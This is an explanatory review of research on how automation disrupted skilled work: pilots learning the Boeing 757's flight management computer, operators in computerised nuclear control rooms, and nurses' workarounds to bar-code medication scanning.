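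A pilot who switches to heading mode has to remember to switch back. Continental pilots often described typing in a new route and then failing to select the mode that makes the autopilot follow it. One pilot noticed only after about five minutes that the aircraft was drifting away from the route on the map.

Some crews found ways to avoid typing in routes. Airlines stored common routes in the computer under numbers, but the number in a crew's clearance was sometimes missing from the database. A pilot reported that instead of entering the route by hand, crews would try other numbers until they found a route that matched the clearance. This can save time, but crews who check only the first few points instead of carefully comparing the whole route may accept one that differs farther on.

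### How long relearning took

Continental had no aircraft with fully computerised displays until 1994, when it received its first 757s. Wiener, Chute and Moses recruited 150 pilots who were about to train on the 757 and gave them questionnaires on the first day of training, about three to four months later, and after roughly 12 to 14 months of flying. They had usable answers from 147 pilots in the first round, 102 in the second and 99 in the third. About three quarters of the original group had never flown a glass cockpit.

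In the last round, 91 of 94 pilots said they felt comfortable in the 757. Almost half had felt comfortable within two months of starting regular flights, and very few had needed more than six. In Wiener's earlier field studies, pilots had usually taken about a year. The researchers credit Continental's training for the difference.

The change was easier for pilots who already knew the flight management computer. Some had come from the 737-300, which at Continental had the computer but traditional dials, or from the similar 737-500, which had a glass cockpit. Several of them called the training easy, and one was bored in some of the simulator sessions. For one pilot from the older 727, the change was a "quantum leap". The time to feel comfortable therefore covers both pilots who had to replace many of their strategies and pilots who could keep most of them.

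Errors continued even after pilots felt comfortable with the automation. The researchers asked pilots in the second and third rounds to describe an automation error they had made or seen.

| Type of error | After 3 to 4 months | After 12 to 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Programming the computer or autopilot panel | 29 | 23 |
| Missing a speed, altitude or crossing restriction | 16 | 8 |
| Relying too much on automation, or being surprised by it | 8 | 15 |
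| Omitting an action or doing it out of order | 6 | 13 |

After a year, about a quarter of the pilots still reported programming errors, a smaller drop than the researchers had expected. Reports of omitted or badly timed actions doubled, almost entirely because pilots forgot to return to route mode after flying a heading. Pilots' reports about relying on automation also shifted from being surprised by it to depending on it too much. Practice seems to have solved some of the beginners' problems, while other problems became more common as the pilots grew used to the system.

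These figures are counts of pilots' stories about errors, not error rates. Pilots could describe someone else's mistake or a memorable one from long ago, and nobody recorded how many errors went unnoticed. The smaller changes in the table could easily be due to chance.

Some habits from old procedures made pilots perform worse on new ones, an effect called negative transfer. A first officer tried to fly an approach with the wrong autopilot function because he was following the logic of his previous aircraft. Another pilot complained that colleagues brought procedures from the Airbus they used to fly. A third had to report straying from an altitude for the first time in 22 years of flying, after an approach to Los Angeles with several altitude limits to set along the way.

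Pilots did much of the relearning after their formal training ended. In the second round, 28 pilots asked for a working copy of the computer's keypad to practise on outside the simulator. Several said that training had taught them which buttons to push, but that they really learned by flying regularly. Pilots told Hutchins and colleagues that they had learned 70% of what they knew about automation this way.

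Pilots could forget some of their training if they had to wait before flying regularly. In one report to NASA's system, a first officer qualified on an automated aircraft in June but did not get a position until October. By then he had forgotten the finer points of programming the computer. On one flight the captain set a new altitude on the autopilot panel, but nobody entered it in the computer. The aircraft stayed at 39,000 feet until a controller asked whether it had climbed.

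The Continental results probably show relearning under good conditions. No pilot called the training unsatisfactory, a result the researchers contrast with Wiener's 1989 study and the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report*. The Australian investigators surveyed 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, more than 12 times as many as finished the Continental study. Their recommendations cover air traffic control, autopilot modes, system design and flying skills as well as training, so they evidently did not think pilots would overcome the problems through practice alone.

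The pilots who dropped out of the Continental study may also have had a harder time. Many pilots left the 757, mainly because of its flying schedules, and did not return the later questionnaires. Of the 17 who left but did answer, most missed the automation. Others were glad to return to a three-person crew. One had left partly because of the automation and thought older aircraft made people better pilots.

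### What pilots gained, and what practice could not fix

Most of the Continental pilots thought the 757 was worth learning. In the second and third rounds, they gave 96 answers comparing its workload with that of their previous aircraft. They said it was lower in 48 answers, about the same in 26 and higher in 19. In the other three, they said the work had moved or changed. Opinion was a little more favourable after a year than after a few months.

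Those figures do not fully show how unevenly the work was spread across a flight. Many pilots said they had more to do before departure and around arrival, and much less in between. The 757 also flew long routes, which gave crews more quiet time than short routes would have. In 1997 the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped Mesa Airlines from flying between Fort Worth and Houston because it was concerned about the workload that automation created on such a short flight. A DC-9 pilot responded that he could set up his own aircraft for the trip in ten seconds.

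Some of the extra work on the 757 came from the smaller crew rather than the flight management computer. Many pilots had come from aircraft with a flight engineer, who managed the fuel and other systems, read checklists and radioed the company. The 757 had only two pilots, so they took over some of these tasks. Pilots who asked for the third crew member back were objecting partly to a staffing decision that automation had made possible.

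The map was the clearest benefit. Pilots kept it on their main navigation display about 95% of the time. One pilot who had moved from the 757 to a DC-10 explained that a glance at the map had shown where the runway was. In the DC-10, the pilot had to work out the runway's approximate position from separate instruments. Several others who had left the 757 also missed the map.

New cockpits may also have made flying safer. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Phase 1* cites Boeing figures in which accident rates generally fell with each technological advance over 30 years. But newer aircraft also had other improvements, so the figures cannot show how much of the fall was due to flight management computers.

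The argument that the disruption is temporary is strongest for individual pilots. Most of the Continental group soon felt comfortable, and between the second and third rounds they became less likely to say there were modes they did not understand. One pilot found the workload much heavier than before in the first year, about the same in the second, and lighter at the start of the third.

Experience helps much less with late changes from air traffic control, because they create new work however well the pilot knows the computer. A practised pilot can type faster and is better at judging when not to type, but the crew still have to enter the change if they want the computer's help. Continental pilots complained about this in both rounds. One calculated the ideal moment to start descending, but controllers began the descent 100 miles too early or too late.

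Better equipment could remove some of the typing. Some of Continental's 757s could receive data by radio link instead of through the keypad, which one pilot found very helpful when it worked. Another crew had already entered their data by hand when the computer began flashing a request to load it automatically. They were not sure what would happen if they ignored the request, so a feature meant to save them work gave them another problem to solve. All of these surveys are from the 1980s and 1990s, so their counts should not be read as error rates for crews flying today.

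## Computer displays in nuclear control rooms

In a nuclear control room, the hard part is often finding information rather than entering it, which is mostly the hard part with a flight management computer. Operators monitor the plant, diagnose problems, and plan and carry out a response. If the control room uses computer screens, they may also have to search thousands of display pages for the information they need.

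The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, was concerned that this extra work could affect safety and commissioned a study from Brookhaven National Laboratory. In *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002) concluded that operators' performance can suffer either because the work takes their attention away from the plant or because they avoid the work and miss information they need.

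### From dials to display pages

An older control room is very large, and every alarm, dial and switch has its own place. Most dials show one measurement, and most switches control one component, such as a pump or valve. Operators check the plant by walking along the panels, or "walking the boards". Once they know the layout, they can scan the panels and recognise patterns with little conscious effort.

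In a computer-based control room, operators sit at compact consoles and call up displays on a few screens. Most of the plant's information is out of sight at any moment. This is the same keyhole effect that anaesthetists experienced with their patient monitor. Operators have to know that a page exists, where it is and how to get to it. O'Hara and colleagues cite a remark by Vicente, Mumaw and Roth that operators used to monitor a plant mainly with their eyes and now do it with their hands.

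Operators may also use the screens to control the plant, instead of the switches found in older control rooms. At one plant outside the US, an operator who wanted to change a setting had to open the right display, select the variable, open a second display, enter a value and confirm it. The operator might then need another display to see how the plant responded.

The NRC's overview volume of the study divides interface management into five tasks.

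| Task | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuring | Sets up the workstation's displays and controls | Choosing what each programmable key does |
| Navigating | Finds and calls up a display or control | Going through menus to the page for one pump |
| Arranging | Adjusts the view of the information | Moving a window that covers part of a diagram |
| Interrogating | Asks the interface about its own state | Checking how the current page relates to the others |
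| Automating | Sets up shortcuts for the other tasks | Making one key open a page the operator often uses |

Displaying even a simple graph can take several steps. According to the NRC's notes from a visit to another foreign plant, an operator plotting measurements over time opened a menu, chose the graph option and typed in each measurement's type, its address in the computer, and the lowest and highest values to plot. The operator then checked the entries, sent them to the computer and gave another command to display the graph.

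Flexible screens also let people put information in misleading places. O'Hara and colleagues recount a case that Moray described from a simulator for a twin-engine ship. The controls for the port engine were on the left and those for the starboard engine on the right, but any of the three screens above them could show either engine. A sailor dealing with a fault in one engine put its display above the other engine's controls, then tried to shut the faulty engine down with those controls. After nearly half a minute without success, the sailor suggested that the simulator had a fault.

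### One disturbance, two ways to go wrong

A person needs enough attention and information to do any task well. In most laboratory studies of people doing two things at once, the tasks are independent, so a person can neglect one without harming the other. The primary task in a control room, however, depends on interface management, and both use the same eyes, hands and memory, and sometimes the same mouse.

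O'Hara and colleagues therefore expected busy operators to do the primary task worse in one of two ways. In the resource-limited effect, interface management takes attention away from the primary task. In the data-limited effect, operators concentrate on the primary task and skip interface management, so they lack information they need.

In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water to make steam. If one of the generator's tubes bursts, water from the reactor side leaks into the steam side, which is at lower pressure. The crew has to recognise the leak, identify which steam generator is damaged and equalise the two pressures. Managers at Beznau, a Swiss plant, thought it important to do this within 20 minutes, according to the NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002), by Emilie Roth and John O'Hara.

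Searching for information on a computer display can keep an operator from noticing a warning, an example of the resource-limited effect. For instance, an operator has the reactor's pressure and water level on the screen and wants to compare the steam generators. The operator opens a menu, picks the wrong page, goes back and tries again. Meanwhile, a pump fails to start automatically, and the operator misses the warning on the screen.

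A second operator, in the same position, leaves the display as it is and watches the pressure and water level closely. The operator immediately sees that the pump has failed. But both readings are falling, as they would if the reactor's water were leaking somewhere else, and the steam generator readings that would distinguish the two faults are on another page. Because of this data-limited effect, the operator responds carefully to the wrong fault.

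Telling the first operator to spend less time on the displays could lead to the second operator's problem. An observer would see the first operator changing displays often and the second hardly at all, so a low number of display changes is poor evidence that an interface is easy to use. The plant where the operator plotted the graph had more than 1,100 displays. Staff there estimated that operators changed displays 20 to 25 times in an 11-hour shift and 50 to 60 times in a busy one, which is still only about one change every 11 minutes. The operators may already have had the information they needed on their screens, or they may have been doing without it.

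### Evidence that displays take attention

O'Hara and colleagues drew on published research, interviews with ten specialists, visits to working plants and two simulator studies. The specialists included control room designers, an anaesthetist and a manager who designed interfaces for a bank or similar institution. During the visits, operators walked through tasks such as finding a display, responding to an alarm or changing a group of settings. The researchers count seven facilities but describe in detail only two nuclear plants outside the US and three chemical plants at one American site.

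They found very little research on how interface management affects people in complex jobs, so they relied partly on studies of other work. In one, by Tijerina and colleagues, professional truck drivers on real roads kept to their lanes less well while using a text messaging system, tuning a radio or making phone calls. In another, by Hsu and Shen, thirty engineers monitored a simulated factory and decided how to allocate its resources. Those with overlapping windows took longer and were about 8 to 12% less accurate than those with side-by-side windows or two monitors. The extra time could simply be time spent moving windows, but the lower accuracy suggests that managing the windows also interfered with the engineers' decisions.

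The most direct example from a nuclear plant is an incident that O'Hara and colleagues heard about but did not see. During a simulation, an operator got lost in the displays for about 20 minutes. A supervisor came to help, and the two tried to explain the readings without realising that they were looking at the wrong display. The researchers presume that the operator was neglecting the plant during this time.

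Ulrich and Boring (2018), in *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, tried to measure how much time screens take. They compared two simulator studies in which operators at similar plants started up a turbine, one group using images of traditional panels and the other a digital interface. They divided the work into basic actions, such as looking for information or operating a control, and analysed 253 timings from the panel group and 179 from the digital group. Four of the six kinds of action took significantly longer with the digital interface. When the procedure explicitly told operators to go to a particular display, that step took about 30 seconds on average.

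Ulrich and Boring call these results inconclusive. The operators had trained extensively on the traditional panels, but those who used the digital interface had only a short session on it. The digital group also took longer to give and receive instructions. The time needed to find a display can't easily explain that delay, so the groups or their procedures may have differed in other ways. But 30 seconds is a long time if an operator has to find several displays during an emergency, so the comparison is worth repeating with operators who know the digital interface well.

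### Evidence that operators do without

The evidence for the data-limited effect comes more directly from control rooms. In one of the simulator studies, six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each went through 16 trials with different alarm systems. Some alarms appeared on tiles in fixed places and others in lists of messages on a screen. When a list grew longer than one page, operators were reluctant to scroll to the older alarms, and some stopped scrolling altogether. They also didn't want to remove a graph to make room for more alarms. When they were very busy, they generally abandoned the lists and used the tiles.

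A consultant told O'Hara and colleagues about a similar problem at a gas-cooled nuclear plant in 1984. The computer registered unusually high temperatures in some fuel channels, but operators missed the alarms for two of them. The alarms appeared as lines of text, about 24 to a page, and the important ones had apparently scrolled off the screen. The plant had no fixed alarm tiles. Half an hour later, computer scans drew attention to the temperatures and operators shut the reactor down.

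Some operators avoided interface management even when they had time for it, so high workload can't explain all of the avoidance. This finding comes mainly from interviews at the chemical plants. Staff there said operators tended to choose a few displays at the start of a shift and rely on them, rather than search the others for early signs of trouble. Some preferred to "operate by exception", which meant waiting for an alarm before acting.

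At one plant, an operator received a series of alarms but did not open the displays that would have explained them, apparently because they seemed to be nuisance alarms. The alarms were early signs of a serious failure that was spreading through the plant, and an operator on the next shift discovered it. Each console had only four screens and showed alarms in summary form. O'Hara and colleagues think more screens might have helped, because the operator could have seen the individual readings without searching for them.

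Operators may avoid looking for information because they don't know that it exists or where to find it, or because they doubt it is worth the effort. Several of the specialists said that training on the displays was poor or missing. If so, better training could reduce avoidance in quiet periods, though it would help less when operators know how to find a display but don't have time to do so. The interviews do not show how common avoidance was at the chemical plants, and nuclear operators may behave differently because their training and rules are different.

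### Turning flexible screens back into fixed ones

Many operators in computer-based control rooms found an arrangement of displays they liked and kept it, although designers had often expected them to rearrange the displays for each new situation. Experienced operators at the plant with 1,100 displays each had a preferred set, which they usually called up at the start of a shift and left in place until they needed something else. In the second simulator study, crews chose their graphs at the beginning of an exercise and rarely changed them after that.

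This is system tailoring, as when anaesthetists settled on one layout for their patient monitor. Operators at the plant with 1,100 displays also prepared for changes they knew were coming. Before a small reduction in power, they might call up the reactor power graph and adjust its range to fit the lower values.

A fixed set of displays works less well in an event the operator didn't anticipate. The operator then has to notice that the set is missing something, which is difficult if everything on the screen looks plausible.

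At the plant with 1,100 displays, some operators went back to walking along the control panel to open the displays they needed. Each section of the panel had its own keyboard, with buttons that opened the displays most relevant to that section. Operators could also use a light pen to reach other displays through the menus on any screen, but the pens sometimes misfired, and the extra menu page could take up to six seconds to appear. Operators said they generally walked to the keyboard with the right button instead.

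The designers of the other nuclear plant added more switches and controls in fixed places as their work went on, partly in case the screens failed. At one of the chemical plants, a console had eight screens, and managers planned to add two more. A senior operator wanted 14, so that some could always show the most important displays.

Some operators may simply have preferred the technology they had grown up with. When operators from an older plant moved to the one with 1,100 displays, some were afraid of digital technology or reluctant to learn about it, and some did not adapt well. Operators at the chemical plants wanted information to stay in the same place, but they did not want traditional panels back, even if they had worked with them before. They liked selecting equipment from a diagram of the plant on the screen, and one said that this was easier than remembering how the separate controls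 on an old panel related to each other.

### An expert verdict on a hypothetical upgrade

Other people or automatic systems may catch an operator's error at a console, so poorer performance there doesn't necessarily make a plant less safe. O'Hara and colleagues therefore asked four experts to evaluate an imaginary upgrade that gave a traditional control room computerised displays, procedures and controls, with features taken from the plants the researchers had visited. The experts specialised in interface design, plant operations, calculating accident risks, and the safety analysis reports in which a plant's owner describes the accidents it has considered.

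The experts answered seven questions adapted from an industry method for judging digital upgrades. Each filled in a form alone, and then the group agreed on its answers.

| Could the upgrade... | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| make an accident in the safety analysis report more probable? | Likely | Operators may lose track of the plant's condition or be slow to reach the controls |
| make the consequences of such an accident worse? | Likely | Operators may misread fast-changing information and respond wrongly |
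| make a malfunction of safety equipment more probable? | Likely | Operators may miss early signs of trouble, and damage may follow |
| make the consequences of such a malfunction worse? | Likely | Operators may misunderstand what the readings mean |
| create a new type of accident? | Not likely | Operators may make errors, but it is unclear how these would lead to a new type of accident |
| create a new type of malfunction in safety equipment? | Not likely | It is unclear how operators' errors would lead to one |
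| reduce the formal margin of safety? | Likely | The explanation supports the opposite answer, since new displays do not change the plant's limits |

The formal margin of safety is the gap between the limit that the NRC has accepted for a plant and the point at which something would fail. The seventh answer does not match its explanation, which calls a reduction unlikely. The fifth answer is also unclear, because the NRC's overview volume lists a new type of accident as something the upgrade could cause. Neither inconsistency affects the overall verdict that the upgrade was "likely to be potentially safety significant". Under the method's rules, a single answer of "likely" was enough for that verdict, and the first four answers were all "likely".

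The experts judged it likely that the upgrade could make an accident more probable, which is a much weaker claim than saying that it would. They did not count accidents or estimate how often one would happen, and no plant had installed this particular upgrade. The questions asked only about harm, so the experts did not have to weigh it against any errors that better displays might prevent.

The evaluation is also not independent of the earlier evidence, because the researchers briefed the experts on the problems people can have with computer-based systems, and the experts' explanations largely apply those problems to a plant. The evaluation is still useful for tracing how a missed display could contribute to an accident. O'Hara and colleagues say that such upgrades are not necessarily unsafe and that NRC staff would need guidance to review them. The NRC later produced that guidance.

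### The upgrade at Beznau

The second simulator study gives a more favourable picture of computer displays. Beznau's two reactors started operating in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and their owner was adding three computer systems to the traditional control boards. One handled alarms, another displayed graphs and diagrams of the plant, and the third guided the crew through emergency procedures. Between July and September 1997, researchers on the NRC study followed five crews through simulated emergencies at a training centre in Pennsylvania and interviewed them afterwards.

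The computerized procedure system changed the crews' work the most. With paper procedures, the shift supervisor read through the steps and asked the operators at the control boards for the readings each step required. The computerized system collected the readings itself and showed whether the plant met each step's conditions. Supervisors could therefore work faster and had less to keep in mind, and the board operators had more time to watch the plant. The crews said their workload had gone down, and they did not want to return to the old arrangement.

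These results are compatible with the two effects that O'Hara and colleagues describe, because the procedure system did much of the interface management for the supervisor. With the plant's graph display, crews had to do more of this work themselves. They valued the graphs but said that in an emergency they had no time to open a new one, even though they knew how. Getting to the right graph could take four or five mouse clicks. Instead, operators filled their screens in advance, sometimes with so many small graphs that one screen could show up to 32 measurements.

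Supervisors using the Beznau system did not get lost in the computerised procedures. The system kept the layout of the paper procedures and prompted the supervisor to move to the next step, which may have helped. O'Hara and colleagues describe an earlier trial of a different system in which experienced operators, procedure writers and people who knew the software all lost their place.

The procedure system gave supervisors a new task, keeping the rest of the crew informed. When supervisors had to ask for every reading, the board operators could follow their progress by listening. With the computer, supervisors had to remember to speak and decide what was worth saying. One said a supervisor "needs discipline" to do this. Board operators were sometimes so absorbed in their own monitoring that a supervisor had to repeat a request.

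In one exercise, a steam pipe broke outside the reactor's containment building. The board operators noticed the break and closed valves to isolate it, but did not tell the supervisor. By the time the supervisor reached the step that checked for such a break, the readings were normal again, and the supervisor finished the exercise without knowing that the pipe had broken. The supervisor's not knowing did no harm because the operators had already isolated the break, but the supervisor would have been poorly prepared to manage any complications.

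Beznau's managers had deliberately given the board operators more independence. If safety equipment failed to start automatically, the operators could start it without asking the supervisor. This made their knowledge more important, but it also meant more than one person was assessing the plant's condition.

That independence helped when the computer gave poor advice, which the observers saw three times. During a simulated leak, the procedure called for the crew to cool the reactor. The computer advised them to increase cooling because the average rate over the past hour was within the plant's limit of 55 degrees per hour. The board operators objected because they could see that the reactor had recently been cooling at more than 60 degrees per hour, and the crew decided not to cool it any faster. The crews also correctly overrode the computer in the other two cases. However, the training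 instructor said that other crews had mistakenly followed the advice to increase cooling.

Communication improved over the week, and several crews said it was no longer a problem by the fourth day. This suggests that crews can learn the new task fairly quickly, at least in straightforward emergencies. The instructors had chosen familiar events because it was the crews' first week of simulator training with the new alarm and procedure systems. The systems still had faults, which may have made the crews' experience worse than it would be later.

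Crews reported the reduction in workload in interviews, and the researchers did not measure workload or performance. The study also does not independently support the claim that operators do not adjust their displays, because O'Hara and colleagues had already used its findings as part of their evidence.

Each crew also practised an emergency in which the computer failed. They switched to paper procedures without difficulty, and the board operators went back to reading out measurements. But the failure came early in a simple event, and these crews had used paper for years. The exercise can't show how well operators would cope if they had learned on computerised procedures and rarely used paper ones.

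## Bar-code scanning of medicines by nurses

Mistakes with medicines happen every day on hospital wards, so researchers have been able to measure how bar-code scanning affects safety as well as how it disrupts nurses' work. The NRC had to rely on expert judgement because nuclear accidents are too rare to count before and after a control room upgrade.

In a hospital, a doctor orders a medicine, a pharmacist checks the order and supplies the medicine, and a nurse gives it to the patient. Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, cite an analysis of 334 medication errors, of which 39% occurred when doctors ordered medicines and 38% when nurses gave them. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) point out in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* that errors in giving medicines are the least likely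 to be caught, because nobody checks the medicine after the nurse.

Bar-code scanning adds a check when a nurse gives a medicine. A computer compares the codes on the patient's wristband and the medicine's packet with the doctor's order, to confirm that the nurse has the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) required all 163 of its medical centres to introduce scanning by 2000. By 2013, about two thirds of American hospitals had adopted it, according to *Bar code medication administration systems* (Baysari, Lehnbom and Westbrook, 2013).

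### What scanning adds to a medication round

With paper records, a nurse reads the patient's page, takes the medicines that are due from a drawer, compares the labels with the page, checks the patient's identity, gives the medicines and signs for them. The page also shows orders that a doctor has cancelled or that are still waiting for the pharmacist. Nurses can flag a page as a reminder to themselves, and colleagues who pick up the record see the flag too.

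In the VA's system, the nurse wheels a cart with a laptop and a scanner to the patient. The nurse scans the patient's wristband to bring up a list of the medicines due, then scans each packet. If a packet matches an item on the list, the computer records that medicine as given at the time of the scan. If it doesn't match, a warning appears.

| Stage | With a paper record | Added by scanning |
|---|---|---|
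| Starting the round | Open the record | Find a working cart and scanner, log in |
| Identifying the patient | Ask the patient's name or read the wristband | Bring the scanner to the bed, scan the wristband |
| Checking the medicine | Compare the label with the record | Scan every packet, respond to warnings |
| Giving the medicine | Give it and watch the patient take it | Nothing |
| Recording it | Sign the record | Correct the automatic entry if the patient refuses or takes only part of the dose |
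| Giving it late | Write a note if necessary | Type a reason |

Scanning also removes the task of signing for each medicine, which can make up for much of the extra work on a routine round. But when something unusual happens, the nurse has to correct a record that the computer has already made.

Unlike pilots, who can load a route at the gate, nurses have little freedom to move the new tasks to a quieter time, because they cannot scan a wristband until they reach the patient. Patterson and her colleagues observe that scanning therefore falls in the busiest part of nurses' work.

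Other hospitals' systems differ in some details. In those that Koppel and his co-authors studied, nurses scanned the medicines before the wristband and could override a warning by giving a reason. VA nurses could not override a warning, but they could type in a code's number instead of scanning the code.

### Nurses before and after scanning

Patterson watched seven nurses for 21 hours at one VA hospital before it introduced scanning. She then watched 26 nurses for 60 hours at three hospitals, from one week to 13 months after scanning began. She and her co-authors picked out 67 interactions between nurses and the new system and identified five side effects that could lead to new kinds of error.

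As a side effect, the software removed medicines from the nurse's list without the nurse's confirmation. A chemotherapy drug disappeared after a delay in finding a place to insert the patient's drip. A sedative disappeared while the patient was away from the ward, and an automatic stop order removed an antibiotic. The nurses were surprised, but each time they realised that the patient still needed the medicine and eventually gave it. A less experienced nurse, or one who did not know the patient, might have trusted the list and not given the medicine.

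Doctors also became less aware of what nurses were giving. They could previously read the paper record at the bedside, but most did not at first know how to find the same information on the computer. The VA later improved their access, but all seven junior doctors in a focus group said they did not routinely look at the medication orders in the scanning system, because it took too long. They estimated that they had reviewed each patient's orders about three times a week at another hospital that used paper records. Those reviews had given doctors a chance to notice mistakes.

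At all three hospitals, nurses saved time by skipping parts of the new procedure. Every nurse typed at least one patient's number instead of scanning the wristband. Wristbands scanned less reliably than packets, and nurses thought that typing seven digits was quicker than wheeling a large cart into the room. Some didn't want to wake a sleeping patient. Others preferred to prepare medicines away from the bed, because patients tended to distract them with requests.

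The researchers were also concerned that nurses would give too much priority to whatever the computer measured. The software required nurses to explain late medicines, and several worried that managers could now easily compare how punctual they were. One thought nurses would put off other urgent tasks to stay on schedule. Before scanning was introduced, Patterson had seen a nurse interrupt a medication round to fix the restraints of a patient at risk of falling, which was clearly worth a short delay. The researchers did not show that nurses stopped doing such things after scanning arrived, and they called for more research.

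The last side effect was that unusual orders became harder to handle. Doctors often reduce a steroid dose gradually, and before scanning, they described the whole plan in a note on a single order. One pharmacist estimated that checking such an order used to take less than a minute. After scanning was introduced, Patterson watched a pharmacist spend 17 minutes splitting one into 14 daily orders that nurses could scan. The pharmacist hoped the doctor would not undo this work by rewriting the order in the old form.

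The 67 interactions do not show how often these problems occurred. The researchers were looking for unwanted effects and had observed only one of the hospitals before the change. In nine of the interactions, the system worked as intended by detecting that the nurse had scanned a different medicine from the one the patient should have had. The most common theme, in 15 interactions, was a poorly designed interface, and the researchers did not think any of the five side effects was inherent in scanning.

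### The patient with chest pain

One of the 67 interactions took place on a ward that was unexpectedly short of staff. A nurse had left in an emergency, and another member of staff was at a meeting. A patient was leaving against medical advice, and a new patient then arrived from the emergency department, still having chest pain.

A doctor used a computer to order two medicines for immediate use for a patient with chest pain but did not tell the nurse. The nurse knew what such a patient was likely to need and looked for the medicines in the scanning system. They weren't listed because the system showed an order only after a pharmacist had checked it. The nurse then opened the separate ordering system and found both orders waiting for approval.

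The nurse took the more urgent medicine from another patient's drawer and gave it straight away. The other medicine could wait for the pharmacy. This strategy made good use of the nurse's experience in anticipating the orders, working out where they were, and treating the more dangerous problem first.

The nurse could not record the dose in the scanning system, because nurses could document only the medicines on the screen and this one had not appeared yet. The nurse went on to prepare another patient to go home and scanned the medicine several hours later. The computer then recorded the time of the scan as the time of the dose. Correcting the time would have required a long and confusing series of commands in a different program, so the nurse left it.

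For those few hours, a colleague looking at the screen could have concluded that the patient had not received the medicine, and could have given a second dose. Even after the late scan, the record could have led a nurse on the next shift to delay the next dose, or a doctor to misjudge how well the first one was working. Patterson and her co-authors report no harm to the patient.

The nurse also gave the medicine without a pharmacist's check for allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs, and had to weigh this risk against the danger of leaving the patient's heart untreated. The nurse would have faced the same dilemma with a paper record, but could have written down the dose and the correct time.

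Part of the trouble came from the computerised ordering system, which the hospital had introduced more than a year before scanning. Doctors used to mark urgent orders with a red code on the outside of the paper chart, and neither computer system had an equivalent. The VA was planning a new version of the scanning software that would let nurses record urgent spoken orders before a pharmacist approved them. That would help in cases like this one if the doctor spoke to the nurse.

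### Fifteen workarounds

Koppel, a sociologist, and his co-authors combined research from five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff and attended meetings about the scanning systems. In a formal exercise at one hospital, staff listed 202 ways that giving medicines could go wrong, 92 of which involved scanning.

The researchers also analysed one month of computer records from four of the hospitals, covering 307,698 doses. Nurses overrode the scanning system for 10.3% of the doses, recording a medicine as given without a scan to confirm it. They also overrode the check of the patient's identity in 4.2% of cases.

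From this material, the researchers identified 15 workarounds. In seven of them, nurses or doctors left out a step, such as scanning the wristband or getting a colleague to check a high-risk medicine. In another, nurses recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. The remaining seven changed or added to the procedure. Nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes to carts, door frames and the scanner itself, or wore several patients' codes on their sleeves. Some carried medicines for several patients at once, and some turned off the alarm to avoid disturbing patients.

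The researchers found 31 probable causes. Some were problems with the equipment, such as flat batteries, weak wireless signals and carts too large for the patients' rooms. Wristbands got wet, and patients chewed them. Some packets were crumpled or had no code, and on others a label reminding staff to scan the code covered it. Other causes came from the way the hospital worked. For example, if the pharmacy supplied the wrong size of tablet, a nurse could have the right medicine and still not get a matching scan.

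Most workarounds had several causes, so removing one cause would not necessarily end the workaround. Koppel and his co-authors linked giving a medicine without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes. If a hospital replaced every battery, nurses might still skip scans because of damaged packets or emergencies.

Nurses' explanations for the overrides were often vague. For 24,620 doses, they reported only that the code would not scan, which could mean a problem with the packet, the scanner or the software. They had to give a reason for each override, and a nurse in a hurry might choose whichever was quickest to enter.

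The computer records also don't show some workarounds. If a nurse scans a copy of a patient's bar code on a door frame, the record looks the same as one for a scan at the bedside. Pressing nurses to scan more could therefore reduce a hospital's override rate but lead to more copied bar codes.

*Evaluation of Nurse Interaction With Bar Code Medication Administration Technology* (Carayon, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2007) reports 62 observations of nurses at one of the five hospitals. Koppel's team later used the same observations, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In the 59 observations with a complete sequence, nurses did the steps in 18 different orders. They followed the recommended order in 23 observations and recorded the medicine before giving it in another 21. In about a third of all 62 observations, they gave at least one medicine without scanning it.

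In a later Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen and colleagues, 2020), observers at four hospitals hid the purpose of their visits, so nurses had less reason to follow the procedure more carefully than usual. The observers saw at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 doses (62.7%), according to the 2025 review *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*. This figure can't be compared directly with the 10.3% override rate, because an override is only one way of departing from the procedure.

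### Why a sensible workaround can remove the check

Suppose a patient is asleep and the nurse, who has looked after them all evening, needs only to add a medicine to their drip. Scanning the patient's wristband would mean moving the blankets and probably waking them, so the nurse scans a copy of the wristband's bar code on the cart. The patient gets the right medicine and stays asleep.

Scanning a copy of a patient's wristband code confirms only that the medicine matches that code. The wristband itself identifies the patient because it is attached to them. If a nurse carrying medicines for two patients goes to the wrong bed, the computer will still report a match. It will also record that someone checked the patient's identity, so a colleague reading the record later has no reason to doubt it.

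Nurses rarely see any sign that the workaround is risky, because they usually have the right patient. Each uneventful round makes the scan seem less necessary. The scan is useful mainly in the rare case when a nurse is sure of the patient's identity but wrong, and to the nurse that case looks like any other.

Recording a medicine before giving it has a similar drawback. The software prompts the nurse for confirmation as soon as the packet is scanned, but the nurse may still have to crush a tablet or wait for the patient to swallow several pills. A nurse who records the dose at once has one less thing to remember, but if the patient then refuses the medicine or vomits, the record is wrong until the nurse comes back to correct it.

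Some workarounds give up more safety than others. A nurse who types in the number from the wristband has to look at the wristband, unlike one who copies the number from a list. In an emergency, the delay from scanning may be more dangerous than the chance of a mix-up. Koppel and his co-authors accept that a workaround may help the patient, make no difference or do harm. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) refer to this dilemma in the title of their paper about nurses and electronic medication systems, which begins "I know I shouldn't but …" and mentions using workarounds to be a "good nurse".

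Scanning also changed how nurses solved everyday problems. They could handle most exceptions on paper by writing what had happened, but with scanning they had to find an entry that the software would accept. Koppel's team give the example of a patient who needs 4 mg of morphine from a 10 mg syringe. Scanning the syringe records the full 10 mg, and the nurse must take extra steps to change it. Some nurses gave the correct amount but left the wrong amount in the record.

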